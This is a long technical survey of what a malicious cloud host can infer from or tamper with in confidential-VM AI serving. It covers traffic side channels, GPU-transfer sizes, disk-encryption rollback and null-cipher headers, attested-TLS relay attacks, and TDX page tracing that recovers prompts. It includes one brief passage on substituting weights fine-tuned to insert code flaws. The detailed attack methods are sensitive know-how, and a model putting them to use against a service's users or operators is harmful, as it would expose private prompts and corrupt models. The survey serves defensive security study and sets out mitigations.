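The host can probably identify the topic of some conversations from encrypted network packets. Researchers have done this with commercial chatbots, and the host handles the same packets. The host may also be able to estimate the size of a model and the length of an answer from encrypted GPU transfers. As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have recovered a prompt, an answer or a model's architecture from those transfers.

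### What encryption leaves visible

Encryption hides the content of a message but barely changes its length. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, express this for TLS as

*size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + C*

where *C* is a small constant. The same relation holds for the AES-GCM messages between a guest and its GPU, with the authentication tag as part of *C*.

The host can also see the order of the messages. The guest and the GPU count their messages to detect replays, so the messages on a channel have to arrive in the order the sender encrypted them. Their timing depends on the work, because the GPU can't start on a prompt until the prompt arrives, and the guest can't stream a token until the GPU has produced it.

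The host can estimate the size of a transfer by checking how much of the bounce buffer has changed. This is a better indicator of size than the timing differences that Gu and colleagues measured on the GSP's transfers.

Confidential mode may even make the pattern easier to follow. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) measured the mode's effect on speed using Intel TDX and NVIDIA's B300 GPU. A program can normally overlap copies by using several CUDA streams, which are separate queues of GPU work. In confidential mode, a 32-byte copy from the GPU took 40 microseconds with one stream and 39 with sixteen, so the copies were running one after another. With the mode off, the time per copy fell from 17 to 13 microseconds. A host that watches the buffers would therefore see fewer overlapping transfers than on an ordinary server. The study didn't look for leaks, and most of its B300 figures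 come from single runs. Yin and Wang work for Phala, which sells confidential computing.

### Patterns in AI serving

The table lists inferences that follow from the way AI services work. Nobody has measured how accurately a host could make them.

| Event | Encrypted transfers | What the host might infer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The service loads a model | Many gigabytes to the GPU | The model's size, perhaps its architecture |
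| A prompt arrives | A short list of token numbers to the GPU | The length of the prompt |
| The model generates a token | A small transfer from the GPU | The start, end and length of the answer |
| The service moves KV cache out of the GPU | A large transfer to main memory | The length of the conversation |
| The service restores KV cache | A large transfer to the GPU | That a conversation has resumed, or that a prompt begins like an earlier one |

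The GPU returns each token as a number that takes up the same space whether the token is "a" or "confidential", so the host can't learn the length of a word from this transfer. But if the service handles one request at a time and makes one transfer per token, the host can count the tokens in the answer.

An answer's length can be sensitive. McDonald and Bar Or describe earlier work by Zhang and colleagues, who found that the number of output tokens can depend on the target language of a translation or on the category a model assigns to a text. McDonald and Bar Or also describe an attack by Carlini and Nasr on speculative decoding, a technique that generates text faster when the next words are easy to predict, which makes the timing depend on the content. Both attacks used response times, but a host could look for the same differences in the GPU transfers.

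The host could also estimate length from the size of KV cache transfers. Suppose a model has 32 layers, and each layer stores two vectors of 1,024 2-byte values for every token. Each token then takes up 2 × 32 × 1,024 × 2 = 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB. If the guest moved 256 MiB of cache to main memory, the host could work out that the conversation had about 2,048 tokens. If the service always moved the cache in blocks of 16 tokens, the host would learn the length only to within 16 tokens.

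*When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of confidential computing for AI agents, notes that researchers haven't yet systematically studied side channels from KV-cache access in protected environments.

### Identifying a model from the size of one table

The next calculation is also an illustration, not the result of an attack. A language model has an embedding table, which contains a row of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. Suppose that a published model has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, with 4,096 numbers in each row and 2 bytes per number. The table takes up

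128,256 × 4,096 × 2 = 1,050,673,152 bytes

or exactly 1,002 MiB. If the guest copied it to the GPU in one piece, the host could look for that size in a list of known models.

A match wouldn't be conclusive, because a table with 64,128 rows of 8,192 numbers is the same size. The host could check the match against the model's other tables of weights. Since most layers of a language model have the same dimensions, their sizes would repeat, and the number of repetitions would suggest the number of layers. The host still couldn't distinguish a model from a fine-tuned version with the same dimensions, and it would learn nothing about the values of the weights.

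Splitting the transfer makes this harder, but how much harder depends on how the guest handles the last chunk. If the guest sends the table in 4 MiB chunks, there are 250 full chunks and one with 2 MiB of data. If the next table starts in a new chunk, the short chunk marks the boundary and the host can add up the exact size. If the guest fills the rest of the short chunk with the beginning of the next table, the chunk sizes no longer reveal the boundary. If it pads the last chunk to 4 MiB, the host counts 251 equal chunks, which would fit any vocabulary from 128,001 to 128,512 tokens.

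Dividing a model between GPUs creates a different ambiguity, because half of this table at 2 bytes per number is the same size as the whole table at 1 byte per number (525,336,576 bytes). Parallel loading may also make table sizes harder to infer. Yin and Wang reduced the loading time of GPT-OSS-120B, a model with about 120 billion parameters, from 287 to 8.4 seconds by copying it through several CUDA contexts (separate sessions with the GPU) at once. Chunks from different tables would then mix, unless the host could tell which context each chunk belonged to.

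None of this hides the model's total size. The host could add up all the chunks, or watch how much the guest reads from its encrypted disk when the service starts.

Batching users can similarly blur the pattern of answers. Suppose a GPU generates tokens for 48 users at once and returns 4 bytes for each. The host sees one transfer of 192 bytes per step instead of 48 separate ones. If the transfer then shrinks to 188 bytes, the host can tell that one user's answer is complete. If the GPU always returns 48 entries, with the unused ones blank, the size doesn't change. But the guest still sends each user's text in separate network packets, which the host can also see.

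### Earlier attacks on unencrypted buses

Gu and colleagues cite DeepSniffer (2020) and the Hermes attack as evidence that an attacker could reconstruct a model by snooping on the memory and PCIe buses. Both predate NVIDIA's GPU confidential mode, so neither was tested against it.

*Hermes Attack* (2020) assumes that the host and the GPU are each well protected but that an attacker can attach a protocol analyser to the PCIe connection between them. A PCIe data packet has a header and up to 512 bytes of content. On an unencrypted bus, that content can include the model's weights, so the attacker can read them directly instead of inferring them from sizes or timing.

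Confidential mode on an H100 encrypts the content of transfers, but the packet headers must stay readable for the data to reach the GPU. Someone with an analyser could therefore still record addresses, lengths and times. Gu and colleagues say only that encryption makes this kind of analysis "more challenging". The earlier attacks show that bus traffic can expose a model's design, but not how much of the design an attacker could still recover from encrypted traffic.

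### Packets from a streamed answer

The evidence from network traffic is much stronger. The experiments used ordinary commercial services, not confidential VMs, but the host can also see the size and timing of a confidential VM's network packets. It could apply these attacks without accessing the GPU's buffers.

Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, showed that many AI assistants revealed the length of each token. If a service sends one token per message and the rest of the message has a constant size, an observer can subtract that constant to get the token's length. A huge number of sentences can fit the same series of lengths, so Weiss and colleagues trained a language model to guess the text, giving it neighbouring sentences as context and fine-tuning it on the target assistant's writing style. The model accurately reconstructed 29% of the answers and identified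 the topic of 55%. They demonstrated the attack on OpenAI's ChatGPT-4 and Microsoft's Copilot.

Cloudflare responded by adding random padding to each message. Some other services were already sending several tokens at a time, which hides the lengths of individual tokens.

McDonald and Bar Or, both at Microsoft, tested whether an observer could still recognise a topic. They wrote 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering and sent each version 100 times to each of 28 language models, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from the website Quora. Then they trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the encrypted messages and tested them on versions held back from training.

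Each classifier's score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well it finds the target conversations without false alarms. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and random guessing scores about 50% in this test. In the paper's detailed results, the best classifier scored at least 98% on 13 of the 28 models, though the figure in its summary is 17. Message sizes were usually far more useful than timing. For Mistral Large, the best score was 100% with sizes alone and 64.3% with timing alone.

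McDonald and Bar Or also considered traffic in which only about one conversation in 10,000 concerned the target topic. For 17 models, they projected that an observer could find 20% of those conversations with no false alarms. But even a classifier that made no mistakes on all 11,716 unrelated questions could have a true false-alarm rate of about 1 in 4,000. At that rate, an observer would get about 2.5 false alarms for every target conversation in the traffic, and most of the flagged conversations would be unrelated to the topic. McDonald and Bar Or advise reading their projection conservatively.

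The scores probably don't describe the same services today, because OpenAI and Microsoft added random padding after McDonald and Bar Or reported the problem in 2025. But the host has a better view than the internet provider in their threat model, because it sees the packets before internet delays disturb their timing and can compare them with activity in the GPU's buffers. An attacker with more training data would also do better, according to their tests on GPT-4o.

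### What another customer on the same server could learn

Another customer normally can't see a guest's bounce buffers, but may notice when the guest's transfers slow down hardware they share. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding the layout of models in GPU memory, says that timing attacks on shared connections reveal only coarse properties, such as a model's size or architecture. Two other papers from 2026 report that a customer may also learn the length of a prompt or an answer. Neither tested confidential VMs or GPU confidential mode.

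In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave the attacker and the victim separate GPUs in one server. The attacker's GPU repeatedly read its own buffer in main memory and timed each read. When the victim's GPU wrote to main memory, the attacker's reads took longer, because both GPUs used the same memory controller.

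The delay depended mainly on how many different pages the victim's GPU touched. The IOMMU, the hardware that controls which memory a device can reach, must translate the address of each page, and it looks up the translation in main memory if it isn't in its cache. When the victim moved 4 gigabytes per second, a transfer spread over many pages delayed each of the attacker's reads by about 80 nanoseconds, whereas a transfer that reused a small area caused no such delay. The delay disappeared when Song and colleagues switched off the IOMMU's translation and returned when they switched it back on.

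The attacker could estimate the length of an answer from how long the delays lasted. When the attack separated one request from the next, its ranking of answers by length had a correlation of 0.99 with the true ranking. But it failed to separate the requests for three of the nine victim processes running the larger models. These answers also had preset lengths. When answers ended on their own, the correlation fell to between 0.71 and 0.80. With some models, the attacker could also tell whether the model had refused a request, because refusals were shorter than answers.

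These attacks worked on models that kept part of their data in main memory and wrote to it continuously, and they needed requests at least a couple of seconds apart. vLLM with LMCache, a standard combination of serving software, showed no leak in four configurations, even though it moved KV cache to main memory. Song and colleagues think this may be because its writes came in short bursts.

Copies through a bounce buffer on an ordinary computer gave no signal either, which is encouraging for confidential VMs because they have to use bounce buffers. But in another test, a program that accessed memory heavily from the CPU delayed the attacker's reads by up to 210 nanoseconds. A confidential guest's CPU also uses memory heavily when it encrypts and copies data for the GPU, and nobody has tested whether this would produce a usable signal.

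*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) studies NVIDIA's GH200, which combines a CPU and a Hopper GPU in one module. The GH200 counts how often the GPU accesses each area of main memory. By default, the driver moves the data to GPU memory after 256 accesses. The attacker and the victim had separate slices of the GPU but shared the counters and the driver. The attacker measured how long the driver took to move the attacker's own data, which depended on what else the driver was doing.

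Nazaraliyev and colleagues used these delays to identify which language model the victim was running, with around 90% accuracy. Their estimates of how many tokens it processed were off by 4.6 on average. NVIDIA replied that it didn't consider this a security issue, because the leak was coarse and untrusted customers don't share NVLink, the connection between the CPU and the GPU. The researchers answered that their attack doesn't require customers to share it.

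The victim and the attacker in this study ran in containers, which share one operating system and one GPU driver. A confidential VM has its own driver inside the guest, so the driver delays wouldn't appear in the same form. The shared counters are part of the hardware, and the study doesn't show whether they would leak information between confidential VMs.

### What an attack on the GPU buffers would have to show

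*SparSEEty* (Jo, Park and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a host attack on encrypted AI traffic. The host recovered prompts and answers from a TDX guest, but the guest ran the language model on its CPU, with no GPU. The host watched the virtual disk to see when the guest requested particular weights, then followed the copy out of the bounce buffer to find which private pages received them. It recovered the text from page faults when the guest later used those weights, not from the size or timing of the disk transfers.

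Jo and colleagues find the weights on the disk by reading the guest's partition table and file records from its disk image. Full-disk encryption would hide both, although a host might still recognise a model file from a long series of reads. The attack also requires a copy of the model's weights, which gives the host a reason to identify even a public model. It could then download the weights and use them to attack private prompts.

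An experiment on the GPU buffers would need a confidential VM with a GPU in full confidential mode. It would also need a modified hypervisor to record when and where the buffers change, because a real host can't record from inside the guest. To test whether a host can identify model architectures, researchers could load many known models with different loading programs and driver versions. They would then have to test the method on combinations they hadn't used to train it.

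Recovering information about prompts would be a harder test. The service should handle several users at once, with the batching and caching that real services use. To learn whether the GPU buffers leak anything extra, researchers would need to compare an attacker who sees only network packets with one who also sees the GPU transfers. They would also need to report false alarms at realistic rates and measure how much the monitoring slowed the guest.

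### Padding, fixed rates and batching

McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences on GPT-4o mini, which was highly vulnerable and unusually hard to protect. The scores are again areas under the precision-recall curve.

| Defence | Score without it | Score with it | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random padding in each message | 97.5% | 92.9% | More data to send |
| Batches of five tokens | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text arrives less smoothly |
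| Fake packets at random intervals | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

McDonald and Bar Or measured padding in real traffic but simulated the other two defences on recorded traffic. Batching worked much better for most of the other models they tested, and batches of five or more tokens removed most of the risk. But the attack still scored 99% or more against Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, which already sent about 4.4 tokens at a time, so a service would have to test its own traffic. McDonald and Bar Or consider current attacks impractical against padded traffic, though a score of 92.9% is still far above chance.

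Fixed-rate output gives stronger protection. For example, a guest could send one packet of constant size every 50 milliseconds, holding back tokens that arrive early and sending a dummy packet when none is ready. The host could still learn the length of an answer from the time of the last packet, so the guest would also have to keep sending packets after the answer ends. If the guest padded a 300-token answer to 512 packets, the connection would stay busy for 25.6 seconds instead of 15. The user could still read the whole answer after 15 seconds, but the guest would send 212 extra packets.

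These network defences work against the host only if the guest applies them before it encrypts the traffic. They leave the GPU transfers unchanged, so the host may notice that the GPU has stopped returning tokens while the guest sends dummy packets. To hide this, the guest would need to add dummy GPU transfers, or dummy calculations if the host can also detect when the GPU is idle.

Dummy GPU transfers are fairly slow. Yin and Wang measured a setup time of about 330 microseconds for each copy to the GPU, however small. At 40 steps per second, one extra copy per step would take up about 1.3% of the time. A constant stream of dummy copies would delay real transfers, since copies in the same CUDA context can't overlap. Combining small transfers into one of fixed size makes more sense, because it reduces both the number of setups and the detail the host can see.

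Keeping the KV cache on the GPU removes the transfers that would reveal when the service saves or restores a conversation, and it can also make the service faster. When the service had to restore its cache in one test by Yin and Wang, confidential mode increased the wait for the first token from 405 to 935 milliseconds. Changing one scheduling setting removed almost all of the extra delay, so an operator may not stop moving the cache for speed alone.

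Keeping the cache on the GPU uses GPU memory. At the earlier example's 128 KiB per token, 10 gigabytes would hold the cache for about 76,000 tokens. A service that ran out of space would have to accept fewer users, limit the length of conversations, or delete old cache and recalculate it. Recalculation keeps the data on the GPU, but it takes time, and the host might notice a longer pause before the answer begins.

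For servers with several customers, Song and colleagues tested two defences against their attack. Placing the customers on different memory controllers reduced the delay from 336 nanoseconds to 0.3, but it restricts where the provider can run each job. The other defence pads the victim's transfers so that they always cover the same amount of memory. With 256 MiB of padding, the attacker did no better than chance. The victim then has to keep using that memory, and Song and colleagues haven't measured how much this would slow a real AI service.

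## Can the host alter model weights, prompts or answers?

The host can alter a model's weights without causing an error if the guest reads them from a disk with no integrity check, and ordinary disk encryption doesn't include one. The host can damage weights on an encrypted disk or restore old ones, but it normally can't choose new values. TLS and the GPU's encryption detect changes to data in transit. The host could alter a prompt or an answer unnoticed only by taking over the guest, for example through a driver, or by getting the user's connection to end at the wrong machine.

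### Damaging weights on an encrypted disk

The host can change anything on an unencrypted disk. In 2019, Li and colleagues changed five bytes of a login program in the bounce buffer. A weight file also passes through this buffer, so the host could set any weight to any value or substitute a different model.

Gu and colleagues describe LUKS, Linux's standard disk encryption, as the usual protection for a confidential VM's disk. The current version, LUKS2, uses a method called AES-XTS by default, according to the security firm Trail of Bits' *Vulnerabilities in LUKS2 disk encryption for confidential VMs* (2025). AES-XTS divides the disk into 16-byte blocks and encrypts each block *P* as

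*C = E(K, P ⊕ T) ⊕ T*

where *T* is a secret value that depends on the block's position. The ciphertext is exactly as long as the plaintext, which leaves no room for an authentication tag. Whatever 16 bytes the host puts in a block's place will decrypt to something, and the guest can't tell whether that is what it stored.

Suppose a weight file uses 2 bytes per weight, so each 16-byte block holds eight weights. If the host flips one bit of a block's ciphertext, the whole block decrypts to random-looking bytes. Its eight weights get new values, the rest of the file stays the same, and the guest gets no error. The host can't choose the new values because it doesn't have the key. Its chance of changing only one particular bit of the decrypted block is about 1 in 2¹²⁸.

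### Restoring old blocks

AES-XTS encryption depends on a block's position on the disk but not on when the block was written, so the host can replace a block with an older copy from the same position. This attack, called a rollback, gives the host more control than random damage does because the old contents were once valid.

The host could restore an earlier copy of an entire disk, bringing back an old version of the model, perhaps one that the owner had replaced because it was too easy to misuse. It could also restore just the file that holds the system prompt. If the owner had overwritten one set of weights with another in the same place, under the same key, the host could combine the two versions, choosing old or new values for each group of eight weights.

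A service that keeps its KV cache on disk may store one user's conversation where it previously stored another's. If the host restored the earlier user's blocks, the model might continue the second user's conversation from the first user's text. AES-XTS would allow this, but whether it worked would depend on how the service checks and indexes its cache.

### A header that turns encryption off

The LUKS2 header at the start of the disk specifies which cipher the guest uses. One option is a "null" cipher, which leaves data unchanged. Trail of Bits found eight confidential computing systems that would accept a header with this setting from the host. The guest would then use a plaintext disk as if it were encrypted, reading its configuration from the disk and writing secrets to it. The host could presumably also put its own model on the disk, which would get around the limits of AES-XTS altogether.

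Trail of Bits had no indication that anyone had exploited the flaw. The maintainers of cryptsetup, the program that opens LUKS disks, released a partial fix in version 2.8.1. It rejects the null cipher for the part of the header that stores the disk's key if the disk has a password, but still accepts a null cipher for the data itself. To exploit that, the host needs a header from a disk that the guest formatted with its own password, which the host can copy from the guest's real disk.

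In the full remedy, the guest copies the header into private memory to prevent a double fetch, then checks the copy and uses it to open the disk. For the check, Trail of Bits recommend an authentication code over the whole header, which Flashbots and Fortanix adopted. Edgeless Systems, Oasis, Dstack, Cosmian and Secret Network instead check that each setting in the header is safe. An owner should also have the key server refuse guests whose attestation reports show an unpatched version.

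Even a sound header ensures only that the guest uses the intended encryption. Contrast, Edgeless Systems' software for running containers in confidential VMs, shipped the partial fix in version 1.12.1. According to the advisory reproduced in Corgea's *Contrast has insecure LUKS2 persistent storage partitions may be opened and used*, Contrast's persistent volumes had no integrity protection, so the advisory left tampering out of its assessment.

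### Checks that detect damage and rollback

Linux offers two integrity checks for disks. The first, dm-verity, is for disks that never change. It stores a tree of hashes, with a hash of every block at the bottom and a single root hash at the top. The kernel checks each block against this tree when reading it. If attestation covers the root hash, the host can't substitute an older disk, because its root hash would differ. The host could start an older guest that expects the older disk, but the attestation report would show this and the key server could withhold the key.

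The other check, dm-integrity, is for disks that the guest also writes to. It stores a tag beside each sector. The tag must depend on a secret key, because the host could recalculate an ordinary checksum after changing the data. With a keyed tag, the guest can detect a damaged sector, but not an old one that the host restores together with its tag.

An owner can also sign a hash of the weight file. The guest hashes the file it has loaded and compares the result with the signed hash. This detects damage and any mixture of versions, but a complete old model with its old signature still passes the check. To prevent that, the guest must get the current model's hash or version number from a source that the host can't roll back.

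| Protection | Damaged weights | Complete older version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AES-XTS alone | Silent | Silent |
| dm-verity with an attested root hash | Read fails | Read fails |
| dm-integrity with a secret key | Read fails | Silent if the host restores the tags too |
| Signed hash of the weights | Guest rejects the file | Silent unless the guest also checks the version |

The signed hash also doesn't protect weights that the guest reads from disk again after checking them. Some inference programs map the weight file into memory and let the kernel read parts of it from disk as needed. The kernel may discard a part after the program has hashed it, then read it again, and the host can return different data the second time (a double fetch). To prevent this, the guest has to keep the checked copy in private memory until it has sent the weights to the GPU, or use dm-verity, which checks every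 read. Hashing also takes time, about 70 seconds for a 140-gigabyte model at 2 gigabytes per second.

The weights rarely change, so dm-verity fits them best. It doesn't keep them secret, so a proprietary model also needs encryption. Logs, caches and saved conversations change too often for dm-verity, so the guest needs dm-integrity for them, plus an outside record of the latest version if a rollback would do harm.

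### Changes on the way to the GPU

If the host changes the encrypted weights on their way to the GPU, the AES-GCM check fails and the job will probably stop. A program that ignored the error might continue with whatever was already in the GPU's memory, so loading software should treat any failed copy as fatal.

The same check covers prompts sent to the GPU and tokens sent back. The host may be able to reorder some control calls, but that wouldn't let it write new weights.

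### Could a few changed weights matter?

The effect of random damage depends partly on how the model stores its numbers. Many models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the fraction. Most weights have a magnitude well below 1, but a random bfloat16 number is equally likely to have any exponent, so its magnitude has about a 43% chance of exceeding one million. A garbled block of eight weights has about a 99% chance of containing at least one value that large.

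A weight that large would probably dominate the calculations that use it and turn the model's output into nonsense. The disk would report no error, but anyone reading the answers would notice the damage, and an operator could catch it by running a few test prompts after loading the model. If the damaged block is in the embedding table, however, the problem may be harder to spot. Each row of the table affects the output only when its token appears in the text, so damage to the row for a rare word could go unnoticed for a long time.

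Models that store weights as 8-bit integers limit the damage, because a garbled weight stays within the format's normal range. *Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) tested an image-recognition network of this kind. Flipping 100 random bits lowered its accuracy by less than one percentage point. But flipping 13 of its 93 million bits, selected by a search for the most harmful ones, reduced its accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, which is no better than guessing among the test's 1,000 categories.

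The attacker must be able to choose which individual bits to change, which the host can do on an unencrypted disk but not under AES-XTS. With that control, the host could also replace the whole weight file instead of changing only 13 bits. For example, it could substitute a copy of an open-weight model fine-tuned to give biased advice on one subject or to insert flaws into code. Test prompts on other subjects wouldn't reveal the change, but a hash of the weights would.

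Li, Hetzelt, Gu and their colleagues all tested shared I/O in confidential VMs, but none of them altered a model. Li's change to the login program came closest. The bounce buffer wouldn't make a weight file harder to change than the login program, but the work shows only that a host can replace a few bytes on an unencrypted disk.

### Prompts, answers and the right machine

TLS adds an authentication tag to each piece of data and counts the pieces. If the host alters, repeats or reorders part of a prompt or an answer, the receiver's check fails and the connection ends. The host can also cut the connection partway through an answer. The user's software should then mark the answer as incomplete, but poorly written software might show the partial text as the full answer.

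This protection works only if the user's connection ends inside the right guest. An ordinary TLS certificate shows that the server holds a key certified for the service's name. A malicious cloud provider might be able to get one, because certificate authorities often check who controls a name by contacting the server, and the provider carries that traffic.

Attested TLS is meant to deal with this by having the guest send attestation evidence during connection setup, so the user's software can check what it is connecting to before sending a prompt. In 2026, researchers described two ways to defeat it, known as diversion and relay.

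A diversion attack sends the user's connection to a different machine that runs the same software. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) found that in the protocols it studied, attestation evidence replaces the usual certificate, so the user's software learns what the server is running but not whose server it is. An attacker who has broken into one machine running that software, anywhere in the world, can divert other people's connections to it.

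Public lists of approved software don't solve this. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes how the app compares the server's measurements with a ledger kept by a third party. This establishes that the server runs approved code, but a compromised machine running the same code would have the same measurements. *TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that diversion is dangerous only if it leads to a machine where physical attacks are feasible, and proposes checking which organisation the machine belongs to. This works as long as the organisation can keep attackers away from its hardware.

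### The relay attack behind CVE-2026-33697

SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), a news summary from July, runs the two attacks together. But NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail* describes a relay attack. It affects versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 of Cocos AI, a system for running AI jobs in confidential VMs, on both SEV-SNP and TDX. Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, in *TLS and TEEs*, the developers' response, explain how it works:

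1. The user's software sends a random number, which the attacker passes on to the genuine guest.
2. The guest creates a new key pair and requests an attestation report that contains a hash of the public key and the random number. It puts the report in its certificate.
3. The attacker, who has somehow obtained the guest's new private key, presents this certificate to the user and completes the connection in the guest's place.
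4. The user's checks all succeed, because the report, the random number and the public key are genuine. The attacker can now read and alter both prompts and answers.

The attestation report shows that a genuine guest created the key, but not that the same guest is at the other end of the connection. In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) used ProVerif, a tool that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks, to test seven ways of linking the report to the connection. None prevented a relay attack.

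Step 3 is the weak point of the attack. A host that can see only shared memory doesn't have the private key, and Miladinovic and colleagues say their old design was secure as long as the key stayed inside the guest. Cocos AI also created a new key for every connection, so the attacker would have to steal each one during the handshake. An attacker who could do that could probably also steal the prompt from private memory.

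Keys can also leak in other ways. Sardar (2026) points out in a conference talk that the owner may deliver the key to the guest from outside, which means someone else has held it. Sardar and colleagues add poor randomness as another risk, citing a flaw that could make AMD's Zen 5 processors return insufficiently random numbers while reporting success. If a guest's random numbers are predictable, an attacker may be able to calculate the connection's encryption keys, and a better link between the report and the connection wouldn't prevent that.

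*TEE Anchor* considers it robust to include the server's certificate in the attestation report, assuming that only a physical attack could leak the key. Sardar and colleagues classify such designs as vulnerable and say they can fail without physical access. Hetzelt's driver exploits support this claim because they gave a host control of the guest's kernel through software alone.

Sardar and colleagues also note that CVE-2026-33697 has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, while several published attacks on the processors score between 2.5 and 5.9. They conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest parts of confidential computing. The comparison overstates their case, because the relay attack behind this CVE requires a leaked key, and attacking the processor is one way to get it.

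### How the makers responded

| System | Response by September 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Cocos AI | Accepted the finding and changed the protocol in version 0.9.0 |
| Privasys | Accepted the finding and moved attestation to after the handshake |
| Edgeless Systems' Contrast | Published an advisory on 29 July, but Sardar and colleagues still consider it vulnerable |
| Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp | No acknowledgement in the timeline by Sardar and colleagues, who still consider it vulnerable |

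These assessments come from an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the internet's standards body, though the ESORICS 2026 conference accepted the underlying paper after peer review. Meta had already fixed a related problem. According to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), Meta's attestation reports originally contained no timestamp or random number from the user's software, so an attacker who broke into a server once could have saved a report and its TLS keys and used them indefinitely. Meta's updated specification combines a random number with the server's public key, as Cocos AI did before version 0.9.0.

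*Beyond the Identity Crisis*, by Oina and Miladinovic, describes Cocos AI's new method for linking an attestation report to a TLS connection. The user's software and the guest first set up the connection. Each then calculates a value from the connection's secret keys and a new random number, and the guest includes a hash of this value and its public key in the attestation report. An attacker in the middle has separate connections to the user and the guest, with different keys, so the value used in the guest's report doesn't match the one the user's software calculates.

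This addresses the relay attack but may not prevent diversion, because a compromised machine could set up its own connection and produce a matching report. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) therefore proposes linking attestation to the current connection and checking the service's identity separately. The user's software must also enforce the link. In August 2026, Cocos AI published two more advisories, both rated 9.1, one of which concerned software that could accept an SEV-SNP report with an empty or missing linking value.

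## Can the host get the same secrets without using the buffers?

Yes, and for prompts the evidence is much stronger than anything shown with encrypted GPU transfers. Researchers watched which parts of private memory a guest used while it tokenized a prompt, and recovered more than half of their test prompts exactly. GPU encryption doesn't prevent this, because tokenization normally runs on the CPU. Other attacks break the protection of private memory itself and could also expose the weights and the keys for the GPU traffic, but they require a processor flaw or physical access to the server.

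### How the host can watch private memory

Memory encryption hides the data a guest reads and writes, but not which memory locations it accesses. The host allocates the server's memory and runs on the same processor as the guest, so it has two ways to observe these accesses.

The host can find out which pages a guest uses by blocking them. When the guest tries to use a blocked page, the processor interrupts the guest and reports the page to the host. The host records the page, unblocks it, blocks the previous one again and lets the guest continue. This gives the host a list of pages in the order the guest used them. Li and colleagues used this method to find a guest's packet buffer in 2019.

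On SEV-SNP, the hypervisor controls the page tables, so it can block a page by changing the page's permissions. Intel tried to prevent this on TDX by giving the TDX module control of the corresponding tables. But the module still accepts requests from the host to block a range of pages, because the host needs this to move a running guest to another server. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) shows that a malicious host can use these requests to get the same ordered list.

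A list of pages isn't enough to identify a word. In one model that Hornetz and colleagues attacked, each 4 KiB page of the token table held about 59 tokens on average. The host can narrow down the possible tokens using the processor's cache, which keeps copies of recently used memory in 64-byte lines. On TDX, a host that tries to read a private line gets only zeros, but it can still detect whether the guest has a copy of that line in the cache.

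Hornetz and colleagues found four methods of observation on TDX:

| Method | What the host does | What the host learns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SEPTrace | Blocks pages and waits for the guest to need them | Which page the guest used |
| Load+Probe | Times its own attempt to read a private line | Whether the guest recently read or wrote the line |
| TSX-Probe | Tries the read inside a hardware transaction, which fails if the guest has cached the line | Whether the line is in that core's cache |
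| MWAIT-Probe | Puts a processor core to sleep until something accesses the line | When the guest used the line |

With Load+Probe, an attempted read took about 350 clock cycles if the guest hadn't touched the line. On one of the three Intel processors tested, the same read took at least 150 cycles longer if the guest had read the line, and longer still if the guest had written to it. The host can use Load+Probe from any core. TSX-Probe works only on the core that the guest is using, but it gives a clear yes or no without measuring time.

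Google's engineers anticipated some of this in a 2023 review of TDX. They suggested that a host might misuse page blocking and the sleep instruction, but they had no TDX hardware to test the idea on.

To compare the cache methods, Hornetz and colleagues attacked an AES implementation that looks up values in a table. TSX-Probe succeeded every time after 100 encryptions for each value of the input byte, which took 89 milliseconds. MWAIT-Probe needed 5,000 encryptions and succeeded 97.7% of the time. The experiment recovered only part of the key's first byte, not the whole "secret key" mentioned in the paper's abstract. OpenSSL disables this AES implementation by default because it is well known to be vulnerable to side channels. The test measures the methods' accuracy well, but it doesn't show that a host could obtain the AES keys a guest uses for its GPU traffic.

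### How looking up tokens reveals the prompt

A tokenizer looks up the number for each piece of text in a vocabulary of 100,000 or more entries. Searching the whole list every time would be slow, so it usually divides the entries among thousands of short lists called buckets. A formula called a hash function turns the text into a bucket number, and the tokenizer searches that bucket until it finds a match.

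In an example from Hornetz and colleagues, the text "Hello" belongs in bucket 2,813, where the entry for "PAINT" comes first. The tokenizer reads the "PAINT" entry, which doesn't match, and then the "Hello" entry, which is on a different page. A host that knows where the entries are can recognise "Hello" from these two accesses, even though it can't read either entry.

Sometimes the accesses fit more than one token. The entry for "fection" comes right after "Hello" in memory, so the cache activity may fit both. The host can rule out "fection" because it belongs in bucket 1,712, and the visit to "PAINT" showed that the tokenizer was searching bucket 2,813. If the tokenizer finds its match on the first page it visits, the host doesn't have this clue. Hornetz and colleagues then pick the candidate nearest the start of the page, which is usually right.

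The tokenizer also looks up many pieces that don't end up as final tokens. It builds tokens by joining shorter pieces, so for a prompt that begins with "Please" it tries "lea", "ase" and "Pl". These lookups fill the host's record with fragments. But the tokenizer then looks up the final tokens of each line in their original order, so the record also contains the prompt as readable text.

### What TDXRay recovered

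The attack begins with a search for the token table, because the guest's memory manager scatters the table's pages. Hornetz and colleagues send their own prompts to the service and watch which pages are accessed. For Meta's Llama 3.2, the table's 128,256 tokens took up 2,175 pages, and finding them took about six hours. The search was close to 100% accurate, but inference ran about ten times slower while it was under way. They describe a way to cut the number of prompts from about 4,000 to roughly 120. The pages stay where they are until the inference program restarts, so one search is enough for any number of victims before then.

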